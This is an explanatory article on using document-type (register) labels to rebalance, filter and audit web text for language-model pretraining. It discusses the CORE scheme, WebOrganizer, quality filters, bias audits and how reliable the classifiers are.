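# Using document-type labels to balance and filter web text for training language models

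## What document-type labels are and what they are meant to do

A document-type label is a tag for the kind of text a web page contains, such as a news report, a recipe, a forum thread or an advertisement. The web pages collected to train language models come without these labels, so a developer who wants fewer advertisements or more tutorials in the training text has no direct way to select for that. Researchers use classifiers to add the labels. The idea comes from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large bodies of real text, and researchers began applying it to language model training in the 2020s. Advocates expect the labels to help with problems such as unbalanced training text, toxicity and leaks of private data.

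### From a web crawl to training text

A language model gains most of its language ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Most pretraining text comes from web crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save a copy of each page. The Common Crawl foundation offers a free archive of these copies, and most open research starts with it.

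The pipelines that turn Common Crawl's archive into training text largely share the same core design, according to *FLUX* (2026). First, an extraction tool takes each page's archived HTML, the code from which a browser builds the visible page, and keeps the main text while discarding menus, buttons and footers. A second program identifies the language. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies, which build up because successive crawls visit the same pages. Next, heuristic filters apply simple rules about length, repetition, the share of unusual characters or blocklisted words. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) notes that rules requiring closing punctuation fail in languages that end sentences without it.

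Rules catch garbage more easily than fluent text with no useful content. Many recent pipelines therefore add a quality filter, which uses a classifier to score every document and keeps those with the highest scores. The filter behind the FineWeb-Edu collection is a small model that predicts a larger model's ratings of educational value. The filter behind DCLM, another open collection, gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The last step is sampling, in which the developer decides how much of each part of the remaining text to use for training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues divided their web text into 24 topics, set a share for each, and repeated the best documents within a topic up to seven times.

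Some teams swap the middle steps and apply heuristic rules before deduplication, as *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) did. Together the two steps cut 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion, and each trial model trained on 29 billion of those.

This standard sequence does not record what kind of text a document is. Developers of earlier collections such as the Pile had a rough idea, because they assembled them from named sources like Wikipedia, Reddit and books, but FineWeb and DCLM draw on Common Crawl alone. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with those of FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and finds that none of the four extracts metadata such as publication dates. Extraction also removes most of the layout that would help a reader recognise a page at a glance. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), marked headings survive in 0.12% of FineWeb documents,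 against 33.3% in a collection of PDF files that were converted with much of their structure intact. The paper warns that seven of the ten rows in its table come from samples of unrecorded size and date, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the figures were considerably off.

The mix of text can even shift without anyone intending it. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) changed the deduplication step between two releases of a collection in almost 200 languages. The earlier release compared documents only within each crawl, while the later one compared them across all crawls for most languages. The most frequent specific types in the earlier release were narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles. In the later one they were news reports and, in the larger European languages, descriptions of things for sale. Oepen and colleagues think the new deduplication is the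 likely cause, since Wikipedia pages recur across crawls, though the later release also drew on almost five times as much Common Crawl data. They could see the shift only because both releases had document-type labels.

### Topic, source, quality and document type

A page's document type is different from its topic, source and quality, though they are easy to confuse. *Untangling the Unrestricted Web* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a Swedish page that helps show the difference. The writer describes eating scrambled eggs with smoked pork before going into the forest to pick berries, and recommends the dish for a Sunday. The ingredients and cooking steps follow.

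The page's topic is food, so it would fall under "Food & Dining" in Wettig and colleagues' scheme. Its source is the website that hosts it. Crawlers record web addresses, but there are too many sites to organise a corpus by source. In their 200-billion-token sample, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million smaller ones. An address can also be misleading, since a page under "/blog/" may be a company announcement or a diary.

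Quality is usually recorded as a single number. A filter for educational value would probably give the breakfast page a low score, but you couldn't tell from that score whether the page was a recipe, a sales pitch or a song. Idahl and colleagues object that a single score mixes several properties. A carefully reasoned legal analysis may score low because it doesn't teach step by step, while a page that scores well may contain heavy commercial bias or someone's personal details. Their system records 18 properties separately, including content type.

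Henriksson and colleagues give the page two document-type labels, "Narrative blog" and "Recipe", because it contains both a story and instructions. They call such a document a hybrid. Wettig and colleagues allow only one label, for the most prominent type, so the same page would be either a "Personal Blog" or a "Tutorial", the category that contains recipes.

Topic and document type turn out to be nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information,

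NMI(T; F) = 2 I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F)),

where H(T) and H(F) are the uncertainty about a page's topic and about its type, and I(T; F) is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. A value of 0 means that neither gives any information about the other, and 1 means that each determines the other. They found about 0.10. They also let a program group pages by similarity without any categories to guide it. The groups followed topic (0.46) much more closely than type (0.13), which suggests that a developer who wants to sort by type has to label for it deliberately.

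Myntti, Repo and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Intersecting Register and Genre*, using different categories and a million web documents. They compared document types with subject-like book categories such as "Medicine & Health Sciences". Knowing a document's type lowered the uncertainty about its book category only from 2.229 to 2.073 bits.

### Register, genre and the CORE scheme

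In linguistics, a register is a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use. Dinner conversation and scientific articles, for example, differ in grammar because the speakers and writers have different purposes and different amounts of time. "Genre" is an older, competing term with roots in discourse analysis, and in literary studies it often concerns content as well. Henriksson and colleagues consider the difference between register and genre mostly negligible for automatic classification. Wettig and colleagues use "format" to mean a page's style, intent and venue. "Document type" covers register, genre and format.

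Register matters because grammar and word use vary with it, as measurements in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) show. In samples of 1,000 clauses like the one in "I thought (that) you did it", speakers and writers kept the optional "that" 14% of the time in conversation, 73% in newspapers and 94% in academic prose. The possessive with an apostrophe and s occurs about 800 times per million words in conversation, 2,300 times in academic writing and 9,000 times in newspapers. Common verbs also take different objects. In conversation people "have" dinner, fun or a baby, while in informational writing things "have" an effect on something or implications for it. Biber concludes that the average over a general corpus does not accurately describe any register in it. His evidence comes from speech and edited print, and much of the web follows looser conventions than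 either. But if his conclusion also holds for the web, the proportions of registers in a web corpus determine which variety of a language a model sees most.

Linguists began treating the web as a corpus well before it was used to train language models. Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze wrote in 1997 that the problems of genre classification become noticeable only in large, mixed collections like the World Wide Web, and Henriksson and colleagues trace the modern foundations of the field to a 2003 article by Kilgarriff and Grefenstette. By 2020, the year of the *Proceedings of the 12th web as corpus workshop*, sorting web texts by genre, register or "text type" was a research area of its own. However, most early datasets were weakened by leaving out pages that fitted no category, because researchers chose the categories first and then looked for matching pages. Classifiers built on these datasets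 therefore had no examples of such pages.

The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which Egbert, Biber and Davies published in 2015, was the first corpus to represent the unrestricted web. They gathered nearly 50,000 pages through near-random Google searches for common three-word sequences, and four crowd workers classified each page. They kept a label if at least two workers agreed on it. They developed the categories from the pages, ending up with eight main registers and nearly 50 subregisters.

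Henriksson and colleagues use a shorter version with nine main registers, the ninth being machine-translated text, and 16 subregisters. They dropped some large subregisters whose language was not distinctive and kept a few small ones, such as recipes, that are easy to recognise.

| Main register | Subregisters | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | News report; sports report; narrative blog | A newspaper's account of last night's match |
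| Informational description | Encyclopedia article; research article; description of a thing or person; FAQ; legal terms and conditions | An encyclopedia entry on volcanoes |
| Opinion | Review; opinion blog; denominational religious blog or sermon; advice | A customer's verdict on a restaurant |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell; news and opinion blog or editorial | A hotel's page about its own rooms |
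| How-to or instructions | Recipe | A guide to changing a bicycle tyre |
| Interactive discussion | None | A forum thread about a broken boiler |
| Spoken | Interview | The transcript of a radio interview |
| Lyrical | None | The words of a pop song |
| Machine-translated | None | A shop page that software has turned into clumsy Finnish |

Every page labelled with a subregister also gets the label of its main register, so a recipe is also labelled as a how-to page. A story that isn't news, sport or a blog gets the label "Narrative" with no subregister.

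Other groups, many of them at the University of Turku, then built corpora on the same plan in Finnish, French, Swedish and further languages, which made it possible to train one classifier for many languages. In *Towards better structured and less noisy Web data*, Laippala, Salmela and colleagues (2022) applied such a classifier to OSCAR, a widely used collection filtered from Common Crawl. They took 524 million texts in 14 languages, removed boilerplate, and published the remaining 351 million as Register Oscar, with labels for the main registers. Labels produced at this scale need checking, because the classifier put the vast majority of Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Urdu documents under Narrative, and Laippala and colleagues left the reason for later work. Oepen and colleagues have since retrained the Turku classifier and applied it to 104 languages.

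### What a developer can do with a label

Once pages carry labels, a developer can reweight the corpus, filter it, or show the labels to the model.

Reweighting changes the mixture, meaning each document type's share of the training text. If a type makes up a share p of the corpus and the developer wants a share q, the developer samples it at q/p times its natural rate. The supply of documents limits how far a share can be raised. In Register Oscar, 164,105 of the 214 million English documents are labeled Lyrical, which is less than 0.1%. Ettinger and colleagues avoid repeating any part of their data more than about four to seven times, and even seven copies of every lyrical document would raise the share to only about half a percent.

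Filtering removes either every document of a type or only those that fail a further test. The further test can matter a good deal. For example, a conference paper and a bank statement may both link a named person to an employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. The remaining option, metadata conditioning, leaves the corpus unchanged and places the label before each document during training, so that the model can learn to associate the label with the text that follows. Developers can use web addresses in the same way.

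In the July 2024 version of their article, Henriksson and colleagues list political and demographic bias, toxicity, privacy, reliability and training efficiency as problems of web data, and call register classification "a robust approach to better understand online language use and address these issues". They have since revised the article, which they retitled *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* in December 2024. In the revised introduction, they say that the labels help to balance corpora across "different language use scenarios" and to address toxicity, privacy and political and demographic bias. They give this as a reason for building a good classifier. Their experiments measure how well classifiers assign registers, but they did not train a language model on rebalanced or filtered text.

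The sentence contains four independent claims. The claim about balance across uses requires that changing the mixture of types changes what a model does well. The toxicity claim requires that harmful text be concentrated in some types, or at least differ between types in a way that a filter can exploit. The privacy claim depends on whether a document's type helps to separate personal details that their owner published from details that leaked. The bias claim is the most indirect, because no register in the scheme records who wrote a page or what the writer's politics were. Rebalancing can reduce bias only to the extent that the groups and opinions a corpus neglects are more common in some types of text than in others.

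## Three views on how to control what a model learns from the web

Labelling document types is one way to control what goes into a training corpus. Many developers instead score each document for the property they care about, such as educational value or toxicity. Other researchers argue that no sorting scheme is neutral, and they want developers to describe what they have collected and check what their filters remove. Some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

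### Curating by document type

The Turku group favours choosing training text by its type, as do Wettig and colleagues, who named their labelling system WebOrganizer. This approach rests on the linguistic premise that a model learns whatever variety of language its corpus contains. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) distinguish varieties by who produces the language (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). They argue that every corpus represents some variety, even if its makers never chose one. For example, a handful of emails and transcripts from Great Britain represents British English, though poorly.

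Grieve and colleagues think that many problems with language models come from a mismatch between the variety of language a developer wants to model and the variety in the corpus. Their example is ChatGPT. Its developers adapted it for dialogue, but the dialogue it produces is much less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation. Corpus linguists try to avoid such mismatches by dividing a variety into its parts and sampling from each. To do that with web text, a developer has to know which part each page belongs to.

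The next premise is that different kinds of text teach a model different things. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, associate how-to pages with reasoning about physical objects, and narratives with reasoning about social situations. Which of these abilities matters most depends on what the model is for, so no type of text is good or bad in itself. For example, none of the standard tests that Myntti and colleagues used measures poetic ability, so a model trained on song lyrics was likely to score badly. They point out that this doesn't make lyrical ability unwanted or unnecessary.

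A filter that divides documents into "keep" and "discard" hides these differences. It also builds in an assumption, usually unstated, about what the model is for. A developer could try to change that assumption by rewriting the instructions for the model that rates the pages, or by choosing new reference text, but Wettig and colleagues think it would be hard to encode exactly the right preference that way. With labels, a developer who wants more tutorials can raise the share of tutorials.

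This is also why the categories need names. A developer can reweight groups of pages made by a program, but those groups come without any description of what they contain. Wettig and colleagues wanted few enough categories to survey at a glance, each matching one people already use and covering a reasonable amount of the corpus. Someone who disagrees with the mixture can then see which share to change.

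The argument supports the claim about balance better than the claim about bias, because people of any background can write in any register. Grieve and colleagues expect a model to serve a group worse if the corpus contains too little of that group's language. A developer could balance the registers perfectly and still get most of the forum threads, recipes and reviews from the same few groups.

### Scoring each document for the property wanted

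Documents of the same type can differ greatly. One forum thread explains how to bleed a radiator, and another is a string of insults. A developer who removes forum threads to get rid of insults also loses the advice about radiators, and keeps any insults that appear in blogs and reviews. The developer wants to control a property of the text, such as whether it contains insults, and document type is at best a proxy for that property. A direct test for the property should therefore work better, if one is available.

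Such tests now need so little computation that developers can run them on a whole web crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and *DataComp-LM* (2024) describe two of them, the quality filters used to build FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Most of the experiments on DCLM's filter were about choosing its reference text. Developers can use either filter without deciding in advance which types of document are good, such as encyclopedia articles or forum threads.

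The case is especially strong for harmful content, because a leaked phone number can do damage in any type of document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and removing sensitive personal information across all of a language model's pretraining data. Filtering for harm is well established. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 papers and technical reports and sorted their methods into eight strategies.

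Some advocates of type labels accept part of this argument. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that quality filters select documents more finely than any reweighting of categories can. They also suggest that scoring individual documents may better capture misspellings and factual errors, which their categories don't record.

A scoring system can also give each document several scores. Idahl and colleagues' system records 18 properties separately, which addresses much of the complaint that scoring crudely divides text into good and bad. Someone who favours scoring can agree that "quality" mixes too many things together and conclude that developers need more scores.

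The argument assumes that the classifier has learned the property its makers intended, which *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) gives a reason to doubt. The paper trained a filter in the same way as DCLM's, with explanations and answers to questions as the good examples and ordinary web text as the bad ones. After looking at documents with surprising scores, the researchers suspected that the filter had learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. They were promoting a rival method and examined selected cases, so their analysis doesn't establish how common the problem is. But if they are right, the score that developers treat as a measure of quality partly reflects a preference for one document type.

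Harm is difficult to test for directly because it depends on context. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from pretraining data, calls this filtering a key technique for managing risk. It also lists the difficulties, which include context, classification errors and cultural bias in content moderation. A slur quoted in a court judgment differs from the same slur aimed at a stranger in a forum. A detector that ignores document type may lack some of the evidence needed to judge harm.

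### Documenting the corpus and auditing the selection

Nobody can collect a random sample of all that people say and write, so someone has to select. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, argue that every selection involves a judgement about which language is worth including. Sociolinguists call the often unspoken beliefs behind such judgements "language ideology". Language also varies with region, class and ethnicity, so choosing between kinds of language partly means choosing between groups of people. The filter they studied, a copy of GPT-3's, gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas.

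Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose. They don't expect anyone to find a neutral filter, and they ask developers to publish their criteria for selecting text and their reasons, even if the only reason is that some text was easy to get.

Going back to the unfiltered crawl would not solve the problem, because its proportions also result from earlier choices about what to collect. Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The organisation emphasises that its archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. A developer who wants a balanced corpus therefore has to decide what it should represent.

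In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) propose that the makers of a corpus document where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. They did this for C4, a filtered copy of one Common Crawl snapshot. Google's patent search, which includes patents that software has translated into English, contributed more text than any other website. They also found that a list of banned words had disproportionately excluded text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities, which nobody could have discovered by reading only the finished corpus.

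In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to audit ten filters, and found that some "quality" classifiers behave like topic filters. They add that exclusion isn't always a harm, since some people would rather not have their writing used for training. Audits can also introduce errors. Theirs relied on common pronouns to tell individuals from organisations, so it probably mishandles people who use less common ones such as "xe".

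In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked developers to release the word lists in their filters, along with figures on how often the filters flag text about different groups. In their audit, two annotators would have kept most of the text that the filters flagged.

The same criticism applies to document types. In their impact statement, Wettig and colleagues write that there are many valid ways to classify the web and that theirs is not a definitive "ground truth". They warn that a small set of categories can obscure important phenomena. Myntti and colleagues also think register classification is probably not exempt from the biases of other curation methods. For example, the CORE scheme places sermons and religious blogs under Opinion. A developer who cuts opinion pages to reduce political bias would also cut these, perhaps without noticing.

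Even with documentation and audits, a developer has to decide what to train on. An audit can show that a filter removes one group's writing twice as often as another's, but the developer still has to decide what proportion would be fair and how to reach it.

### Where the views are compatible

Developers can combine type labels with scores. Wettig and colleagues first use the mixture to set how much text to take from each category, then take the highest-scoring documents in that category. The score a page needs therefore depends on its category, because a forum thread is ranked against other forum threads and not against encyclopedia articles.

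A similar method is already in use for topics. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reconstructs the filtering of Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. WebOrganizer's classifier assigns each page a topic, and the page must pass a quality threshold that depends on that topic. A developer could use document types in the same way.

Labels are also useful to people who distrust selection, because labeling a document doesn't remove it. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a collection that includes register labels as metadata, so that users can make "informed decisions when sampling from the data". The collection also includes the classifier's confidence in each label, so users can set a stricter or looser threshold.

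A developer can audit a filter simply by comparing the share of each document type before and after it runs. Myntti and colleagues add that outside researchers and users can learn from the labels what kinds of text a model was trained on. Gururangan and colleagues ask for a greater diversity of genres in training data, which a developer can hardly check without labelling genres.

Publishing document-type labels for every page doesn't commit developers to using them to select training text. The disagreement is mostly about whether selecting by type gives developers control they couldn't get more directly.

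### The questions of fact that divide them

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that experiments can establish, such as whether the labels are reliable. Henriksson and colleagues note that human annotators often disagree about registers, and that some pages are hybrids or have no clear register. If a classifier makes many mistakes, the developer will train the model on a different mixture from the one intended, and the labels will be poor documentation of the data.

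The mixture of document types also has to affect what the model learns. A model might learn much the same things from any sufficiently varied collection of text, in which case document types would help describe a corpus but give a developer little influence over the result.

Even if the mixture of document types matters, labels may add nothing beyond what quality scores already provide. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring pages chooses documents within each type, but it also changes each type's share of the data, because some types score better on average than others. Wettig and colleagues call the result an "implicit domain mixture". If that mixture is already the best one, labels are redundant for selection. Otherwise, a developer can improve on it by setting the shares deliberately.

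For toxicity, personal information and bias, the question is whether the problem differs mainly between types or within them. Suppose type t makes up a share p_t of the corpus, and a proportion r_t of its documents are toxic. The overall proportion is r = Σ p_t r_t, and the variation between documents splits into two sums:

r(1 − r) = Σ p_t (r_t − r)² + Σ p_t r_t(1 − r_t).

The first sum measures differences between types and the second measures differences within them. For example, a corpus might contain 500 forum threads and 500 recipes, with 50 toxic documents in total. If each type contains 25 of them, the first sum is zero, and removing every forum thread leaves the proportion of toxic documents at 5%. If all 50 are forum threads, removing the threads eliminates the toxic text but also discards 450 harmless documents.

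Even in the second case, the differences between types account for only about 5% of the total variation, because nine out of ten threads are harmless. So when a problem is rare, a document's type can be a useful warning sign but a poor reason to delete the document. A developer might instead use the type to decide where to run a more compute-intensive detector, or how strict to make it.

The answer may depend on the problem, since personal information could be common in a few document types while bias could appear in all of them. Dodge and colleagues found that New York Times articles in C4 differed in sentiment between passages mentioning Jewish people and passages mentioning Arab people, while articles from Al Jazeera did not. Both are news organisations, so changing only the total share of news would not remove the difference between them.

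## How reliably document types can be labelled

Researchers label document types by training a classifier on pages annotated by people, or by training a smaller classifier to imitate a large language model's annotations. Both kinds of classifier get most clear-cut pages right. Classifiers trained on human labels do much worse on pages that fit no document type well, and somewhat worse in languages without training pages. When a document type is rare, even a low error rate can mean that many pages with its label belong to another type.

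### The pages that people annotated

Henriksson and colleagues trained their classifier on the Multilingual CORE corpora, which contain 72,504 annotated web pages in 16 languages. The training data comes from five languages: English (47,853 pages), Finnish (10,751), Swedish (4,275), French (4,105) and Turkish (2,763). The other eleven are used only for testing, and each has between 68 pages (Farsi) and 1,186 (Indonesian).

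The English labels come from the crowd workers who annotated the original CORE. At least three of the four workers agreed on 69% of the texts. For the other languages, trained annotators with native-level skills labelled the pages, usually one per page, and could assign up to two labels. When a second annotator checked samples, the two agreed on 80% of Finnish pages, 78% of French and 84% of Swedish. The trained annotators were probably more consistent than the crowd workers, although agreement among four people and agreement between two are different measures.

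The English pages also differ from the ones a developer would want to label. They come from Google searches, while most of the other pages come from Common Crawl, which contains more commercial pages and legal notices. The English set has few pages of either kind and no machine-translated pages. Henriksson and colleagues suggest building a new English set from Common Crawl.

### From a page to its labels

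The classifier is a fine-tuned version of XLM-R Large, a 561-million-parameter language model pretrained on Common Crawl text in 100 languages. Henriksson and colleagues used 70% of the annotated pages in each main language for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

The researchers turned each page's labels into a list of 25 ones and zeros, with one position for each register and subregister. They also tried treating main registers and subregisters as unrelated categories, which worked much worse.

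English has 17 times as many pages as Turkish, so a model trained on pages drawn at random would learn mostly from English. The researchers instead picked a language at random, with equal chances, and then a page in that language. In early trials, this raised the Turkish score by 3 points and lowered the English score by 2.

XLM-R accepts at most 512 tokens, so the researchers used only the beginning of each longer page, which earlier work on English had found to be the most useful part. The median page has 400 to 600 tokens in most of the languages and about 800 in English. Cutting pages short doesn't seem to lower the score much on average, since a similar model that accepts 2,048 tokens scored the same.

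For each page the model produces 25 numbers between 0 and 1, one per label. Training adjusts the model to reduce the binary cross-entropy,

L = −Σ_k [y_k log p_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − p_k)],

where y_k is 1 if the annotators gave the page label k and 0 if they didn't, and p_k is the model's number for that label. The penalty grows as p_k moves away from y_k.

The page then receives every label whose number exceeds a threshold, so it can have several labels or none. With a lower threshold, more of the pages that should have a label get it, but so do more pages that shouldn't. Henriksson and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best micro F1 score.

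### How often the labels are right

Micro F1 pools the decisions on all labels and pages:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of labels the model assigned correctly, FP the number it assigned wrongly, and FN the number it missed. The classifier averaged 77% across the five training languages on the full scheme of 25 classes. The score was lowest in English (72%) and highest in Swedish (81%). A model trained on English alone scored slightly higher in English, at 74%. The researchers think the crowd workers' labels are inconsistent with those of the trained annotators.

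For some uses, the micro F1 figure overstates how well the model labels documents. Common registers count for more than rare ones because they contribute more decisions. Macro F1, which averages the class scores with equal weight, was 71%. Micro F1 also gives partial credit. If the model labels a sports report as a news report, it gets the subregister wrong but still scores for "Narrative".

The classifier's performance varied a good deal by register. It did best on machine-translated and narrative pages and worst on lyrical and spoken ones, with how-to and opinion pages also below average. Song lyrics and transcripts are so rare that models trained only on one of the smaller languages barely learned to recognise them. Adding pages in other languages to the training data helped a lot.

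No change the researchers tried raised the average much. A version of XLM-R with 3.5 billion parameters also scored 77%. Using only the nine main registers gave 79%, and X-GENRE, a rival scheme with nine categories, gave 77%. More Finnish pages would probably not have helped, because the model already performed well after the first thousand. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that scores on these datasets have a ceiling of around 80%.

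### Whether the ceiling lies in the texts

They believe the cause is the web itself, where many pages don't clearly belong to any register. To test this, they trained the classifier on four fifths of the pages, had it predict the labels of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every page had a prediction from a model that hadn't trained on it. A program called Cleanlab then flagged the 24% of pages where the prediction differed strongly from the annotators' label. A model trained and tested on the other 76% scored 91%.

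Cleanlab flags pages on which a classifier disagrees with the annotators, so removing those pages from the test will raise the score whether the page is ambiguous, the annotator made a mistake or the classifier misclassified a clear page. Most of the improvement came from changing the test. The ordinary model, trained on all the pages, scored 89% on the unflagged pages and 42% on the flagged ones.

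Another result is hard to interpret. The model trained only on unflagged pages scored 59% on the full test set, and Henriksson and colleagues conclude from this that difficult pages are useful in training. But they also report that this model scored 91% on the unflagged pages and 39% on the flagged ones. Three quarters of the pages were unflagged, so its overall score should be nearly 80%.

The better evidence for their explanation is that such different models level off at about the same score, and that people disagree too. But people may disagree about a clear page if the labelling scheme has no category that fits it. One of the flagged examples urges readers to go without meat on Mondays. Most readers could easily say what this page is, but the scheme has no subregister for campaigns. Since the page sells nothing and isn't an editorial, the annotators labelled it "Informational persuasion"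 with no subregister.

Reliability also depends on the labelling instructions. In *Babbar26 main × genre*, Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026) used a new dataset of 1,111 pages from 1,006 websites, mostly in English and French. Two sets of annotations agreed on the genre of 84.5% of pages. After the researchers added rules for doubtful cases and annotated the pages again, agreement rose to 97.1%. This probably overstates how well the rules would work on new pages, since the researchers wrote them after seeing the disagreements on the same pages.

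Their five genres, "Article", "List", "Landing", "Item" and "Interaction", are also much easier to tell apart than registers. Annotators choose between them by layout, so a shop's grid of products counts as a list even though the page exists to sell things. Bournonville and colleagues cite agreement figures for older schemes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. CORE reached 0.53 with 56 subcategories and 0.66 with its eight main categories, while GINCO, a Slovene corpus with 24 categories, reached 0.71. A developer who adopted the five-genre scheme would have more consistent labels but couldn't use them to balance news reports against encyclopedia entries, since both are presumably articles.

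Errors can also arise before classification, when a tool extracts the main content from a page. Annotators of the same dataset marked which parts of each page were main content, and found a median of 5,824 characters on pages with a median total of 29,037. They agreed least about articles, where it can be hard to separate the text from comments and related material. A classifier labels whatever text the extraction tool keeps, so if the comments under a news report are kept, it may label the page as a discussion.

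So the ceiling probably has several causes, including vague pages, gaps in the scheme and inconsistent annotation. A developer labelling a whole crawl has to deal with the difficult pages, so 77% is a better guide than 91%. Discarding pages with uncertain labels is easy with HPLT 2.0, the multilingual collection that publishes the classifier's confidence in each label, but it changes the mixture. Cleanlab mostly flagged pages with no subregister, so a developer who discarded uncertain pages would lose a disproportionate share of general narrative and informational text.

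### Pages that belong to two registers

Hybrids, which combine document types, make up as much as a quarter of web documents, according to earlier research that Henriksson and colleagues cite. The Swedish breakfast page has a clearly separate story and recipe, and it gets four labels: "Narrative", "Narrative blog", "How-to or instructions" and "Recipe". The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, so it could have missed the recipe if the story before it had been longer.

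Other hybrids mix their purposes throughout. A blogger may express opinions while telling a story, and a page of advice may consist partly of neutral instructions. Some pages receive two main register labels but no subregister label, probably because they lack the specific features of either. These hybrids are harder to divide than a recipe blog, and there may be no correct place to divide them.

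Henriksson and colleagues report their highest score, 79%, for a model trained without hybrids and tested on all pages. They suggest that hybrids give the model conflicting signals during training. The 79% score is doubtful, however, because they also report that the same model scored 83% on non-hybrid pages and 55% on hybrids. Hybrids make up more than a fifth of the pages, so those two scores would combine to about 77% at most.

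The table's caption suggests another explanation. It describes the groups as hybrids and non-hybrids "in dataset and predictions", and the percentages add up as though the researchers had sorted one ordinary model's results by whether the annotators considered a page a hybrid and whether the model did. If so, the ordinary model scored 79% on non-hybrid pages and 71% on hybrids, which together give roughly the usual 77%.

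Both readings fit the researchers' main conclusion about hybrids, that the difficulty is in recognising them. If the table does sort one model's results, the model scored 82% or 83% when it was right about whether a page was a hybrid, and 55% to 59% when it was wrong. The measure itself causes part of that gap, because a page that gets two registers instead of one can't receive full marks.

A developer who reweights the data also has to decide how to treat hybrids. If the plan is to triple the recipes and halve the narrative blogs, the breakfast page falls under both rules, and the classifier's output doesn't determine which one applies. Wettig and colleagues allow only one label per page, which avoids the conflict but leaves either the story or the recipe unlabelled.

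### Languages without training pages

To measure how well the classifier transfers between languages, Henriksson and colleagues trained it on four of the five main languages and tested it on the fifth. The average score fell from 77% to 70%. The drop was only 3 points for French and Swedish, but 10 for Turkish. On the eleven languages with no training pages, a model trained on all five averaged 66%, with scores ranging from 51% in Japanese to 82% in Urdu.

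These are rough estimates because some of the test sets are tiny. With 100 Japanese pages, chance alone could easily shift the score by 5 points. The Urdu score may also overstate how well the classifier works. In the human annotations that Laippala and colleagues published for Urdu, 94 of 160 pages are narrative, so a program that labelled every page "Narrative" would score near 60% on the main registers.

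An earlier classifier, trained on English, Finnish and French, labelled the vast majority of Register Oscar's Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Urdu pages as narrative. This may be partly because much of the web in these languages is news and stories. The people who annotated Hindi pages also labelled 82 of the 161 as narrative, more than in any other category.

That would account for a majority, but perhaps not a vast majority. The test pages came from a different sample of Common Crawl, so the proportions needn't match exactly. For Bengali and Swahili, neither group had any annotated pages to compare with. The collection's 24,800 Swahili texts also contain only 1.37 million words, or about 55 each, which gives a classifier little text to work with.

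HPLT 3.0 has register labels in 104 languages, but the Multilingual CORE corpora contain test pages for only 16. For most of the other languages, developers will have to annotate some pages themselves to check whether the labels are reliable.

### Topic as a shortcut

A classifier can also label pages correctly by relying on their topic rather than their form. If many of the forum threads in its training data are about cycling, it may learn to treat cycling as a sign of a forum. It would still do well on test pages from the same source, but it might miss threads on other subjects and mislabel cycling news as forum threads.

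Henriksson and colleagues measured which words contributed most to a document-type classifier's decisions. They repeated this over 50 rounds of training on different parts of the data and kept the words that contributed consistently. For English discussions, these included "answers", "question" and "thread", which are plausible signs of a forum, but the topic word "cycling" was also among the top ten. For spoken texts, the list included "interview" and "speech", along with "philosophy" and "architecture".

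The researchers think these words come from particular documents, and the method they used is known to pick out topical words. They examined only two registers in three languages and didn't measure how many errors the shortcut causes. A direct test would be to train the classifier on forums about some subjects and test it on forums about others.

To try to prevent this problem, Wettig and colleagues told the language model to ignore overlaps between the words on a page and the description of a category, and to classify a research paper about the law as academic writing, not as a legal notice. Their topic and format labels were nearly independent, so the format labels can't depend heavily on topic. Some pairings are still strong, such as documentation with software development, though most online documentation probably is about software.

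### Labels from large language models

Human annotation is slow and requires new annotators for each language. Wettig and colleagues replaced the annotators with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They drafted category definitions based on existing web directories and advertising categories, had Llama classify sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading its answers. They merged categories that models had trouble telling apart, such as comment sections and forums. The final set has 24 topics and 24 formats, including some formats that CORE doesn't separate, such as "Listicle", "Customer Support" and "Truncated".

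For each page, the researchers gave Llama the web address, the text, five worked examples and the categories in random order, and Llama answered with the letter of a category. They recorded the probability Llama gave to every letter, so that a smaller classifier could learn from these probabilities as well as from the chosen answer. Training a small model to reproduce a large one's output is called distillation.

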